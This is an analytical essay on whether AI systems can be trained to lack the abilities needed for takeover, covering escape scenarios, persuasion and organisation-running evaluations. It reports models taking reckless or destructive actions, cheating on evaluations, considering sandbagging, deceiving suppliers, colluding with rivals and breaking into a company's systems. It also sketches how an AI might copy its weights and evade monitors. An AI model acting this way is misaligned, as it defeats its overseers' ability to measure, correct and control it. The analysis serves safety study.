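# Can powerful AI systems be trained to lack the abilities needed for world takeover?

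## What does it mean for an AI system to lack the abilities for takeover?

In an AI takeover, AI systems would gain control over humanity's future that people could not reverse. People who worry about this usually imagine a system, or many copies of one, that pursues aims its developers never intended and achieves them despite human resistance. No takeover has happened, so arguments about it depend on predictions about the goals and abilities of future systems.

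An AI takeover would require a system that has both the ability to take over and the wish to do so. A system that has the ability but not the wish is a very powerful helper. If a system wants to take over but lacks the ability, any attempt will fail and warn everyone else. Disaster can therefore be avoided by building systems whose aims are safe, or by building systems that are powerful at ordinary work but cannot do what a takeover would require.

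A sceptic about takeover can argue that this second outcome will happen without anyone arranging it. All complex software has bugs and all people have blind spots, so a general AI will probably have some too. Its developers will find and fix the flaws that hurt its performance at its job, but they have much less reason to fix the others. Bobby Fischer, the world chess champion, believed wild conspiracy theories that didn't harm his chess. Similarly, an AI might be superb at the work its developers built it for and bad at something they never had in mind, such as taking over the world.

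The weak point of this argument is that conquering the planet is not one odd skill that sits apart from useful work. It would draw on many skills, and developers may well train a general system to be good at most of them:

- strategic planning
- getting people to do what it wants
- controlling physical systems
- cybersecurity
- research into powerful new technologies
- engineering
- running large organisations
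- communicating with people and with other AI systems

A company could want an AI with every ability on the list without any thought of takeover. Many people would be glad to have an AI run a multinational corporation, for example, and it would do that job badly if it neglected planning, persuasion and organisation. Fischer could stay chess champion while neglecting whether his beliefs about conspiracies were true, but running a corporation has far more in common with taking control over people than playing chess has with judging conspiracy theories.

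The list shows that developers have ordinary reasons to teach AI systems abilities that would help in a takeover. It does not show that they have to teach all of them, or that one system will be good enough at all eight, since specialists often beat generalists. Even a system with every ability on the list could lose to the people and other AI systems that opposed it. But the sceptic can no longer assume that powerful systems will lack some of these abilities by default. Someone may have to create those gaps deliberately, and whether that is possible depends on how a system gains its abilities.

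### How a general system comes by its abilities

A general system is a single AI model trained for a wide range of tasks, unlike a specialised system, which does one. Today's general systems are mostly large language models. A large language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns input into output. Developers train the model by adjusting its weights in stages.

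Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model reads a huge amount of text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training procedure then adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. This minimises the model's total prediction error, measured as the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the token at position t and p is the probability the model gave it after reading everything before it.

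Predicting text well takes a good deal of knowledge. Working out what a computer program does helps a model predict the next line of code, and keeping track of what each side wants helps it predict the next remark in a negotiation. Nobody draws up a list of skills for the model to learn at this stage. Unless the developer filters out text on persuasion, military history and network security, the model trains on it along with text on cooking and football.

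Post-training covers the later stages of training, which turn a text predictor into a model that does what people ask. Developers often begin by showing the model examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task several times and a person, another model or an automatic check (such as running tests on code) scores each attempt. The procedure makes the model more likely to do what it did in the better attempts and less likely to do what it did in the worse ones, then moves on to the next task. On a long task, such as repairing a large piece of software, the model may take hundreds of steps and use search engines and other programs. Rewarding a good result strengthens whatever habits led to it, which likely include careful planning.

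The AI company Anthropic briefly describes both stages in its *System Card* (2026), the safety document for its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic pretrained the models on public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models, using several methods to clean and filter the data. It then put them through a "substantial" period of post-training, meant to produce an assistant that acts on values the company has written down.

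A developer can therefore try to keep an ability out of a model by leaving out some of the pretraining text or some of the post-training tasks, but neither method gives precise control over what the model learns to do. The weights don't have a separate, labelled part for each ability, and one skill can serve several purposes. For example, a programmer who wants to repair a security flaw and an attacker who wants to exploit it both have to find it first.

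### Four reasons why a system may not do something

Suppose someone asks an AI system to break into a company's network and gets nothing useful back. At least four facts could explain this failure.

A system may lack an ability because it never learned it. The developer may have removed text on the subject before pretraining, which is called data filtering, or left out tasks that teach it during post-training, which this report calls withheld training. Anthropic used withheld training for Claude Opus 5, a model it released after Fable 5. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that the company deliberately kept cybersecurity tasks out of training. Withholding training doesn't guarantee that a model lacks the skill, because the model can learn a good deal from pretraining text and from practice at related tasks like programming.

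The system may have learned an ability needed for takeover and then lost it. Researchers try to bring this about through "unlearning", which means changing a trained model's weights so that it loses one body of knowledge and keeps the rest.

A system may also refuse to do something it is able to do. Post-training teaches models to turn down some requests, but a model that declines a question about hacking may still be able to answer it. Users discover this when they get the answer by rewording the question or inventing a reason for needing it.

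Finally, the model may know how to help and be willing to, but something outside it blocks the help. Developers often run a classifier, a separate program that sorts text by subject or risk, on what users send and what the model writes. When the classifier flags an exchange, the user gets a refusal or an answer from another model, but the main model's weights are unchanged.

A system lacks an ability only if it never learned it or has truly lost it. The test is whether the system fails even when skilled people try hard to make it succeed. This effort is called elicitation, and it can include better prompts, extra tools and further training. Testers also have to prevent refusals, or they will mistake unwillingness for inability. For much of its testing on biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic used a "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5, without the safeguards that make the model decline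 harmful requests.

The chemistry results from that testing show why the effort put into elicitation matters. The testers found that Mythos 5 made arithmetic errors, could not reliably write or check the notation chemists use for molecules, and had difficulty producing approaches beyond the published literature "without specialized prompting". The notation errors look like a real gap, at least until someone finds a way around them. The difficulty with new approaches is less clearly a gap, since the mention of specialized prompting suggests that a tester who knew how to ask could get more. Anthropic likewise reports that, across the scientific tasks, the model could do more when the user had more expertise and when more effort went into elicitation. A casual test would therefore have underestimated the model.

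A model can also lack an ability to different degrees. For example, it may be able to explain a common type of software flaw but not find a new one in a well-defended system. Any claim that a model lacks cyber ability needs to specify the level it lacks, and the level relevant to takeover is presumably high.

### One model under two names

In June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms, which makes a good test of these distinctions. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public, and Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted partners who defend important software. Anthropic states that the two have the same underlying weights, so they have learned the same things.

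Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differ in the safeguards around their weights. Fable 5 runs with classifiers that detect four subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts at distillation (copying a model's skills by training another model on its answers), and work that would speed up the development of frontier AI. If a classifier is triggered in one of Anthropic's apps, an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the app tells the user. Developers who connect to Fable 5 directly get a blocked request and a reason, unless they have chosen to have another model answer. Anthropic lifts the relevant safeguards for Mythos 5.

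So how good Fable 5 is at hacking depends on whether we mean the model itself or the system that handles customers' requests. Anthropic found Mythos 5 far ahead of Opus 4.8 on tests of skills such as exploit development, which means writing code that turns a software flaw into a way in. Fable 5 performed much like Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks because Opus 4.8 was in effect doing them. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the arrangement works because the older model lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. The protection therefore depends on the limits of the substitute model, while the model the customer chose still has the ability.

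A model can have substantial skill in biology behind such a filter. Anthropic asked six small teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in language models, to design a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Three teams had a specialist in plant disease, and three had a biologist from outside the field. Working with Mythos 5, two of the three non-specialist teams beat all three specialist teams. The teams had 16 hours for work that expert graders estimated would take 40 to 95 working days without AI. Six teams are too few for a firm conclusion about specialists, but the result would be unlikely if the model had no skill in biology. Fable 5 has the same skill in its weights, and its classifiers are meant to keep the public from using the most advanced part of it.

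Press coverage confused lacking an ability with being blocked from using it. The headline of Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) would lead a reader to think that the model could not hack. The article correctly says that Anthropic had blocked the model from carrying out cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic did not claim that the model had lost any ability. In Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026), Dianne Na Penn, who heads product management for research and labs at Anthropic, attributed the timing of the release to greater confidence in the "safety guardrails".

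Customers may never notice the difference between a model that lacks a dangerous ability and one that has it behind safeguards. Anthropic judged its cyber safeguards extremely difficult to break, "though not impossible". The difference matters a great deal to anyone who obtains the weights, because they could run the model without the classifiers. Anthropic concedes that a determined attempt by a sophisticated state could have a significant chance of reaching the model's biological capabilities without the safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights. If the model had never learned the biology, the stolen weights would not contain those capabilities.

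### When the system itself is the adversary

Theft is still human misuse of a model. A refusal or a filter can prevent most human misuse as well as a missing ability would, for as long as the safeguard holds. Takeover is different because the system itself makes the attempt.

Refusals depend on the system's motives, meaning whatever inside it steers it towards some outcomes and away from others. A model that came out of training with aims its developers would reject could keep refusing to help strangers with hacking, because refusing keeps it in service, and then use the same skill to copy its own weights to a computer outside the developer's control. Even thousands of refusals would be poor evidence that a model would not do this. Relying on refusals to prevent takeover means assuming that the system has sound motives, which a system attempting takeover would lack.

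There is some evidence that a model trained to show restraint can take an action even while representing it as out of bounds. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to reach a goal that a user had set, and analysis of its internal workings indicated that it represented these actions as transgressive while carrying them out. The model was serving its users' goals, which is far from plotting. Anthropic rates the risk of serious harm from misaligned actions by its models as very low, though higher than before Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5.

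Filters do better in one respect, because they sit outside the model and keep working if its motives change. But Fable 5's classifiers cover only cybersecurity and some kinds of research, which leaves out most of the eight abilities. Covering the rest would be hard, because strategic planning, persuasion and running organisations are a large part of what customers pay for, and a filter would have trouble telling a plan to take power from a plan to gain market share. A system with strong cyber skills might also attack the computers that run the filter.

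The protection that comes from a missing ability does not depend on the system's cooperation. If a model cannot write a working exploit for a criminal, it cannot write one for itself, whatever its goals. This protection lasts only until the model learns the skill, and people can rely on it only if they know that the model really lacks the skill. A model could hide an ability by failing a test on purpose. Anthropic saw a mild form of this problem even in the helpful-only model, which showed some tendency to consider refusing or underperforming on a small fraction of the harmful or dual-use biology tasks. The company concluded that this did not significantly affect its findings.

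## Which abilities would taking over the world require?

A developer who wants to build a powerful system without the abilities for takeover first has to know which abilities those are. The philosopher Nick Bostrom tried to work this out in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He named six "superpowers", which *Superintelligence 8*, a post for an online reading group on the book, summarises along with their uses:

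- intelligence amplification, for making itself smarter
- strategising, for pursuing long-term aims against opponents
- social manipulation, for winning support and getting out of human control
- hacking, for stealing computers and money
- technology research, for building weapons and surveillance systems
- economic productivity, for earning money to fund the takeover

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), Holden Karnofsky repeats Bostrom's case and then argues that none of these skills would have to be superhuman. He imagines AI systems that can do roughly what a remote worker can do on a computer, and that win because there are so many of them.

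*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposes that developers test models for dangerous capabilities and lists nine to look for. The list covers harm from people misusing a model and from a model with bad aims of its own.

| Ability | Bostrom | Karnofsky | Shevlane and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking into computers | Hacking | Finding security holes in servers | Cyber-offence |
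| Influencing people | Social manipulation | Recruiting allies through lies, threats or promises | Persuasion and manipulation; deception; political strategy |
| Planning | Strategising | Behaving well until an attack can succeed | Long-horizon planning |
| Making weapons | Technology research | Developing weapons, including biological ones | Weapons acquisition |
| Improving AI | Intelligence amplification | Running more copies on the same hardware | AI development |
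| Making money | Economic productivity | Trading and selling inventions | Only as a part of self-proliferation |
| Escaping control | A use of hacking and manipulation | Securing servers that people can't shut down | Self-proliferation; situational awareness |

All three lists include hacking, influence, planning, weapons and AI research. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Karnofsky started from Bostrom's list and all three lists are informed guesses about an event nobody has observed.

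The three lists also differ. Only Shevlane and colleagues include situational awareness, which is a model's knowledge that it is a model and its ability to tell whether it is in training, under test or in real use. They leave out skills that are useful for almost everything, such as understanding text, even though a dangerous model would need them. None of the three lists includes running large organisations. This is odd in Karnofsky's case, since millions of AI systems acting together would need a lot of organising. He doesn't specify how they would do it, except to suggest that they could open email accounts and write to each other.

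### Can one ability buy the rest?

How many abilities a developer has to remove depends on whether a system can use one in place of another. If a takeover needs all of them, removing any one would prevent it, but if the system can substitute another ability, removing one may only change its plan.

Suppose a model running on its developer's servers tries to copy itself to a computer outside the company. It has to find its weights, get past the network's security, hide the transfer from the people monitoring it, and pay for a new machine to run on. If each step has a 0.9 chance of success, independently of the others, the whole plan has a 0.9⁴ chance, or about 0.66. If the developer leaves cybersecurity out of the model's training and the chance of getting past security drops to 0.01, the plan's chance falls to 0.9³ × 0.01, or about 0.007. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate that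 when every step is necessary, lacking one ability can make the whole plan unlikely to succeed.

Suppose a model can't hack but is excellent at trading shares. It could use its profits to pay a criminal to break in, or to bribe an engineer to copy its weights. If it has three independent ways to escape and each has a 0.5 chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.5³, or 0.875. Closing one of them only reduces this to 0.75.

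Several writers think an AI could make up for an ability it lacks. Shevlane and colleagues observe that a model's user, hired workers or other AI systems can supply a missing capability. Bostrom thinks an AI that is strong at AI research could use that skill to build social skills it lacks. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 8*, one reader suggested that an extremely persuasive AI could get human researchers to improve it, and that an AI good at hacking or business could get the money to pay them to do so.

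Another reader in that discussion worried that a trading AI could gather trillions of dollars and spend them on research into more powerful AI. Someone else replied that the world would close the stock markets before it let one trader become so dominant. A third reader thought that a trading system could make some billions, but would have to buy companies and run them to go further.

These replies seem right, though limited. Money only buys what people are willing to sell, and the buyer needs some skill to make use of it. A system that knows nothing about hacking would struggle to tell a good hacker from a fraud. The people it hires might also go to the police. So the lack of an ability offers some protection even when the system can hire people who have it, because the system must then depend on people who could expose it.

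A takeover therefore probably requires at least modest ability in most of these areas and great strength in one or two. Planning would be especially hard to do without, since a system needs it to decide what help to buy. AI research is also important because a system that can train new models may be able to train one with whatever skill it lacks. If a developer removed a system's ability to hack but not its ability to do AI research, the system might soon train a model that can hack.

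### One superhuman system or many ordinary ones

Bostrom's scenario centres on a single system that improves itself until nobody can match it. Karnofsky thinks that AI systems with ordinary human ability could take over if there were enough copies of them. His argument depends on the fact that training a model takes far more computing power than running it.

He takes his figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and assumes that human-level AI arrives around 2036. Training the first such system takes about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, and running one copy takes about 10¹⁴ operations per second. The training computation would therefore be enough to run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, so the computers that trained the system could run about 300 million copies for a year. That is more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves,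 and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers and look for ways to run more copies on each computer.

People could try to switch the computers off. Karnofsky expects the AI systems to prepare for this by finding somewhere safe to run. For example, they could recruit people to rent property and servers in their own names, or pretend to do a company's work while using its servers for something else. A large population of AI systems would not need much space, and could then develop weapons or infiltrate other computers.

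He also considers a world that runs human-level AI on only a tiny share of its computers. He thinks this might be no safer, because an AI could acquire the unused computing power. It could break into a few servers, copy itself, recruit some human allies and make money to rent more servers. Leaving out cyber skills would help a lot here, since the plan begins with a break-in. It would help less if companies were already using millions of copies, because those copies would start with access to much of what they needed.

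Karnofsky's argument depends on the large assumption that the AI systems want to overthrow humanity and will cooperate to do so. He aims to show what would happen if they tried, and leaves why they might try to other posts. The 300 million figure also depends on his guesses about computing costs, though his conclusion would still hold if the figure were several times too high.

Running many copies of a model does not automatically make up for an ability it lacks. A random group of 300 million people would include hackers, generals and salespeople, but if a model cannot hack, none of its 300 million copies can either. No copy could teach the others at first, though they might close the gap by studying hacking or training a new model.

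### Does it matter how good everyone else is?

Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it greatly exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. By this standard, an AI better than any human hacker would still lack the hacking superpower if the world's security experts and their AI tools could together beat it.

Some sceptics take this further and argue that relative ability is nearly all that matters. They think AI systems could become far more capable without any of them coming closer to ruling the world, as long as they all improved together. If every rogue AI faced a thousand equally strong systems on humanity's side, making all of them ten times stronger would not help the rogue. On this view, the danger is that one system or group of systems pulls far ahead of the others.

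Karnofsky replies that a balance of power protects people only if some of the AI systems are on their side. If the systems have aims that conflict with human ones and are willing to work together, the relevant comparison is between the strength of all AI systems and that of all people. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether one company's AI systems would help people against another company's. Having many developers would offer little protection if they all trained their models in similar ways and made the same mistakes.

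Taking over the world seems to be hard mostly because billions of people would try to stop it. Bostrom believes that human intelligence would be enough for a patient, united agent with no opponents to take over much of the reachable universe.

If relative ability matters, then it also matters which companies leave an ability out. If only one company withholds cyber training, its model will be worse at hacking than other companies' models. That makes the world safer if this model would have turned against people, and less safe if it would have helped to defend them. If every company agreed to withhold the training, AI systems in general would be weaker relative to people. But a company that broke the agreement would have the only model that was good at hacking, with no equally skilled AI systems to defend against it.

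### The case that it is too hard

Some people doubt that any AI system will be able to take over, whatever abilities its developers put in or leave out. They argue that people already have the land, factories and weapons, can live and fight without computers, and can delete an AI at any point in its development if they dislike what they see. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in a review of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* quoted in [8], also doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring a large gain in power. Bostrom compares a superintelligence and a person to a person and a mouse. Davis asks whether an elephant and a mouse might be a better comparison, since elephants have much bigger brains than mice but don't rule them.

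One sceptical argument is that an AI could not invent the technology for a takeover by thought alone. Physicists know the equation that describes how atoms behave in a molecule, but solving it exactly takes an impossible amount of computer memory for all but the smallest cases, so they use approximations and check them in the laboratory. An AI that planned to take over by inventing tiny machines made of proteins would have to do the same. Its experiments would take time, some would fail, and people might notice them.

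This argument shows that a takeover would probably be slow, but not that it is impossible. Human scientists also work by trial and error, and they built nuclear weapons. An AI already working in a research laboratory could perhaps run many of the experiments openly if they also had a peaceful use.

Another argument is that some AIs too weak to take over today might act early, even with only a 10% chance of success, because a rival with different aims could appear while they waited to become stronger. Most of them would fail, and each failure would lead to tighter security, stricter laws and more money for safety research.

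The usual reply is that people will keep building more capable systems, so surviving a weak takeover attempt only postpones the danger. The sceptic can answer that the world would be harder to take over the next time. The outcome would then depend on whether people's defences improve faster than AI does, which nobody knows.

A failed takeover by an impatient AI might persuade people to make the next systems safe. A cleverer reply overlooks this because it treats the next generation of AI as already settled. According to that reply, if the AI expects more hostile systems to come next, a warning may come too late to help, and if it expects safe ones, people were going to be fine anyway.

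Karnofsky doubts that the warnings would be so clear. He compares the AI systems to people planning a revolution, who mostly avoid hopeless attacks and rise up when they see a real chance of winning. He expects some incidents along the way, but none bad enough to make the world stop using AI.

The abilities a takeover requires affect how weak a developer would need to make a system at skills like hacking or persuasion. If a takeover is so hard that a system would have to do almost everything brilliantly, making it merely average at one of these skills might be enough to stop it. If a large number of average systems could take over, the developer would need to make them far below average.

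### Losing control without a conquest

In all of these scenarios, AI systems set out to defeat people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control without any such attempt. It points out that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of economic output, and about 60% of output goes to pay for people's work. If AI systems did most of the work, people would lose their main source of income, and companies would have less reason to make what people want.

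Governments could also come to depend less on their citizens. A state that taxes the profits of AI companies instead of its citizens' wages has less need to keep its citizens productive or content. Some oil-rich states already show this pattern. Human soldiers and police can refuse an order to fire on a crowd, which limits what a government can do to its own people. Replacing them with AI might remove that limit. Companies that profited from automation could also use their money to lobby against laws that slowed it down. Firms and countries that kept people in charge would risk losing out to those that didn't.

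People could lose control with no way to regain it even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked and none hacked, plotted or disobeyed. The abilities responsible would be the ones that make AI good at ordinary jobs. A model that knew nothing about cyber attacks or weapons could still replace a company's accountants and managers. Leaving out persuasion might do some good, because Kulveit and colleagues also fear that AI-made culture will exploit human weaknesses, but it would not restore the wages people had lost to AI.

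Shevlane and colleagues left risks of this kind off their list because such risks depend so much on things outside the model. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise places much of the remedy outside the model, in how society adopts AI and whether people can still meet their needs. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of important decisions and taxing AI revenue, but they expect limits on AI influence to be mostly stopgaps, since anyone who avoids them gains an advantage.

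The blogger thezvi considers gradual loss of control a danger in addition to faster, more dramatic ones in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. If so, removing the abilities needed for conquest could still be worthwhile, though it would not reduce the slower danger.

The philosopher Petr Jedlička is less convinced that the slow decline would continue unopposed. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he objects that such scenarios include feedback that would worsen the decline but leave out feedback that would slow it. He expects serious social conflict, because people form opinions about new technology and organise against it. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they think competition and lobbying would make it hard to sustain. Both sides are predicting how people would react to something that has never happened. But if Kulveit and colleagues are right about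 where people's influence comes from, resistance would have the best chance while companies and governments still needed human workers.

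## Does ordinary commercial training teach these abilities?

A company that trains an AI to do people's jobs may unintentionally teach it to plan and to influence people, because so many jobs reward both. In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022), Cotra makes this argument about a training method she calls human feedback on diverse tasks.

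She imagines a company called Magma that wants its model, Alex, to do all the research work a scientist can do at a computer. Magma first trains Alex to predict what comes next in text and video, and then to copy what people do on a computer. Finally, it trains Alex with reinforcement learning on a wide range of hard tasks, such as maths puzzles, StarCraft, poker, writing software and giving business advice. Alex's reward for business advice depends partly on how sensible the advice sounds to human judges and partly on what happens when someone follows it.

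Magma deliberately chooses tasks that call for long-range plans, since a scientist who can't find a way to a difficult goal is not much use. Alex would learn about human psychology even if nobody at Magma intended it. Pretraining already rewards some grasp of how people think, since a model can't memorise every kind of text it has to predict. Reinforcement learning adds to this because people judge Alex's work, and Alex gets more reward if it can predict what they will like and which mistakes they will miss. Cotra compares Alex to an English student who knows how a professor's politics affect the marks.

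Cotra assumes that training of this kind, with bigger models and harder tasks, is enough to produce a model that can advance science on its own. She also assumes that AI companies race to build the most powerful models they can and take only basic precautions against takeover. She uses this last assumption to work out what would happen if companies were that reckless, without claiming that they will be.

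The assumption about training matters most to the question of what a model learns, and Cotra does not defend it in the essay. She assumes that Alex is generally competent. She gives good reasons to expect that a model trained this way would learn to plan and to understand people, but evidence that this happens has to come from models that companies have trained in roughly this way.

### Planning over long tasks

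Customers have a reason to want a model that can finish a week's project, since otherwise someone has to break the project into pieces and check each one. AI companies compete for this work. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 improved most over Opus 4.8 in using computers, in long office projects and in agentic coding, which means writing software over many steps with little supervision. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi's November 2026 coverage of the GPT-6.2 launch, shows that OpenAI's advertised results for the model included tests of legal work and business tasks. Companies that advertise such results presumably train for them.

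The best-known measure of this ability comes from the non-profit METR (2026), which estimates how long a task a model can manage. METR finds out how long skilled people take over a set of software tasks, gives the same tasks to the model, and fits a curve to the results. The curve has roughly this form:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the model's "50% time horizon". The horizon for 80% success is always shorter, and would be a quarter of h if β were 1.

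Models have improved greatly by this measure. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had a 50% horizon of about 3.5 minutes. When METR tested Claude Mythos Preview three years later, its horizon was at least 16 hours. This means the model would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person that long, not that it could work unattended for two days and produce something reliable. METR considers figures above 16 hours unreliable with its present set of tasks.

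Cheating makes the newest models even harder to measure. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, it detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model hid code in its early submissions to find out what the secret tests contained. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The model's horizon therefore depends heavily on whether METR counts these attempts as successes. The cheating is also relevant to takeover, because the model found a way to reach its goal that the testers had tried to block. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

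Some critics think that the time horizons exaggerate what models can do at work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam points out that testers need tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, and real work is messier. He cites data from inside OpenAI and Google that show models completing much shorter tasks than the charts suggest. From June to October 2026, the length of tasks OpenAI's models could complete with 80% success grew far more slowly than forecasters had predicted from METR's chart. This is a serious objection to using the chart to measure office work, but a weaker argument that models can't plan, since both sets of data show them completing longer tasks than before.

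A model can do nearly all of a long task well and still fail it. The Legal Agent Benchmark, from the legal AI company Harvey, gives a model a set of documents and a short request like one a law firm partner might send to a junior lawyer. Experts wrote the criteria for each task, typically about 56 of them, and the model passes only if it meets every one. Anthropic found that Opus 5 met about 94% of the criteria but passed only 24% of the tasks. On tasks Harvey had kept private, it met the same share of criteria but passed 12%.

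If errors fell at random, a model that met 94% of the criteria would meet all 56 criteria in a task only about 3% of the time (0.94⁵⁶ ≈ 0.03). Opus 5 passed more often than that, partly because some tasks have fewer criteria and probably also because its errors cluster in certain tasks. A plan for taking over the world would presumably have more than 56 steps, though it might also leave room to correct mistakes, which the legal test doesn't.

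Models can also lose track of the goal. Anthropic gave two of its models 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that would bind one muscle-regulating protein but not a nearly identical related protein. Mythos 5 delivered all 30, ranked and checked. An early version of Opus 5 got stuck checking its own work in both of its attempts. One attempt produced 17 unranked designs after the model dropped the requirement to avoid the related protein. The other produced no designs, and the model stopped giving any output for the last eight hours. Three runs are too few to rank the models, but the failure is striking because Opus 5 matched or slightly beat Mythos 5 on some of Anthropic's shorter biology tests.

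### Influencing people

Companies want AI to sell things, write advertisements, calm angry customers and negotiate with suppliers. Most of these jobs are legitimate, but all of them require influencing people. A developer can make a model better at them without deliberately training it to manipulate people, by rewarding answers that people like. This is already a normal part of post-training.

There are signs that this has some of the effects Cotra predicted. Anthropic used AI to summarise more than a million transcripts from Opus 5's training, and found a surprising number of cases of the model confidently giving answers it was unsure about. We would expect this if confident answers tend to score better. But Anthropic does not say that scoring caused this, and the model may just be bad at expressing doubt.

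GPT-6.2 Astra, the larger of OpenAI's November models, fits Cotra's prediction less well. thezvi describes it as very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly and very bad at working out what the user wants. This is one blogger's judgement, based on his own impressions and other users' reports. If he is right, training can teach a model to get high scores without teaching it much about people in general, especially when the grader is another AI.

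*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found in direct experiments that AI persuaded people better than champion debaters did. AI was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

An influence campaign requires more than changing minds in conversation. Someone also has to set up and maintain accounts, track the results and adapt when a platform bans accounts. Anthropic tests whether a model can do all this on simulated social media. The model runs a campaign lasting several weeks, either to discourage one candidate's supporters from voting or to inflame divisions within a country. It has to obtain phone numbers and email addresses before it can open accounts, and the platforms limit or ban accounts that behave suspiciously. The person in charge may also change the campaign's aim partway through.

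Anthropic used helpful-only versions of its models, since the normal versions refuse such work. Each model ran each campaign eight times at the highest difficulty, and Anthropic reported its median score out of 32:

| Helpful-only model | Discouraging voters | Inflaming divisions |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Opus 4.8 | 21.0 | 24.0 |
| Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |

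Anthropic concluded that even without its refusals, Opus 5 was well below the level needed to run a campaign by itself and would need substantial human direction for many of the steps. This seems slightly at odds with a score of 26 out of 32. Perhaps the model can earn marks for doing individual parts of the campaign well, while a real campaign could fail because of one bad decision, much as the legal tasks did. Real platforms may also catch fake accounts better than simulated platforms do. But the conclusion is Anthropic's own judgement, and the company doesn't say what score would have changed it.

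The campaign test and the persuasion experiments measured different abilities, so their results don't conflict. Hackenburg and colleagues measured whether AI could win over the person it was talking to, while Anthropic measured whether a model could keep a large operation going. No real voter read any of the posts in Anthropic's test. A system might be excellent at persuasion and still need people to manage its campaign. That need would limit what it could do alone, but the limit would be less reassuring if the system could persuade those people to help.

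AI can also bargain for people without their noticing how well or badly it does. In April 2026, Anthropic set up a marketplace in which Claude models bought and sold real goods for 69 employees, with no human involvement in the deals. The models made 186 deals worth about $4,000, according to *Andon Labs lance Pion* (2026), an article about AI-run companies. Anthropic ran four versions of the market and found clear differences in performance, but the participants couldn't detect them. The sums were small, but people who can't tell how well an AI has bargained for them would also struggle to notice if it bargained against them.

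### Running organisations

There is a market for AI that can run an organisation. In September 2026, Andon Labs, which tests AI by putting it in charge of businesses, launched a product called Pion. It gives AI agents email, a phone, a bank account and a web browser so that they can run a company on their own.

Most business software tasks are smaller than this. AutomationBench, a test from the software company Zapier, puts a model in a simulated company that uses 47 applications for work such as sales, finance and personnel. The model receives a single instruction and has to find the right tools, follow the company's policies, avoid planted distractions and take dozens of steps that depend on each other. It passes only if all the records are correct at the end. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 passed 26.0% of the private tasks, compared with 17.4% for Fable 5 and 17.0% for Opus 4.8. This is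 a large improvement, but Opus 5 still failed about three-quarters of the tasks, which would be unacceptable in an employee.

Vending-Bench 2, from Andon Labs, tests whether a model can stay sensible for longer. The model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, starting with $500. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* explains that the model has to deal with dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. Its score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs. TechFeed reports that Opus 5 led the public ranking with about $11,182. That is less than a fifth of the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs estimates a good human strategy could make, though an average shopkeeper would not necessarily do that well.

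Even so, models have improved a lot at this job. When Andon Labs launched the original Vending-Bench in late 2024, every model failed, and the best of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, emailed the FBI to report a financial cybercrime. According to *Andon Labs lance Pion*, a model first beat the original test's human score in May 2025. The newest models still look poor on the second version, partly because its suppliers and customers are more difficult.

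TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 made some of its money by inventing rival bids to put pressure on suppliers, breaking truces and ignoring refund requests. A model that does this has learned something about bargaining and strategy.

Andon Labs also runs an Arena version, in which several models compete at the same location and can email each other, trade and send money. TechFeed reports that in the July 2026 round, GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with about $3,200. The models knew that their rivals were AIs, but each used a human name, so none could tell which model it was dealing with. Opus 5 still colluded with its rivals. Outside simulations, hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together to break into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026,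 during a test of their cyber skills. Karnofsky's scenario depends on such cooperation between AI systems.

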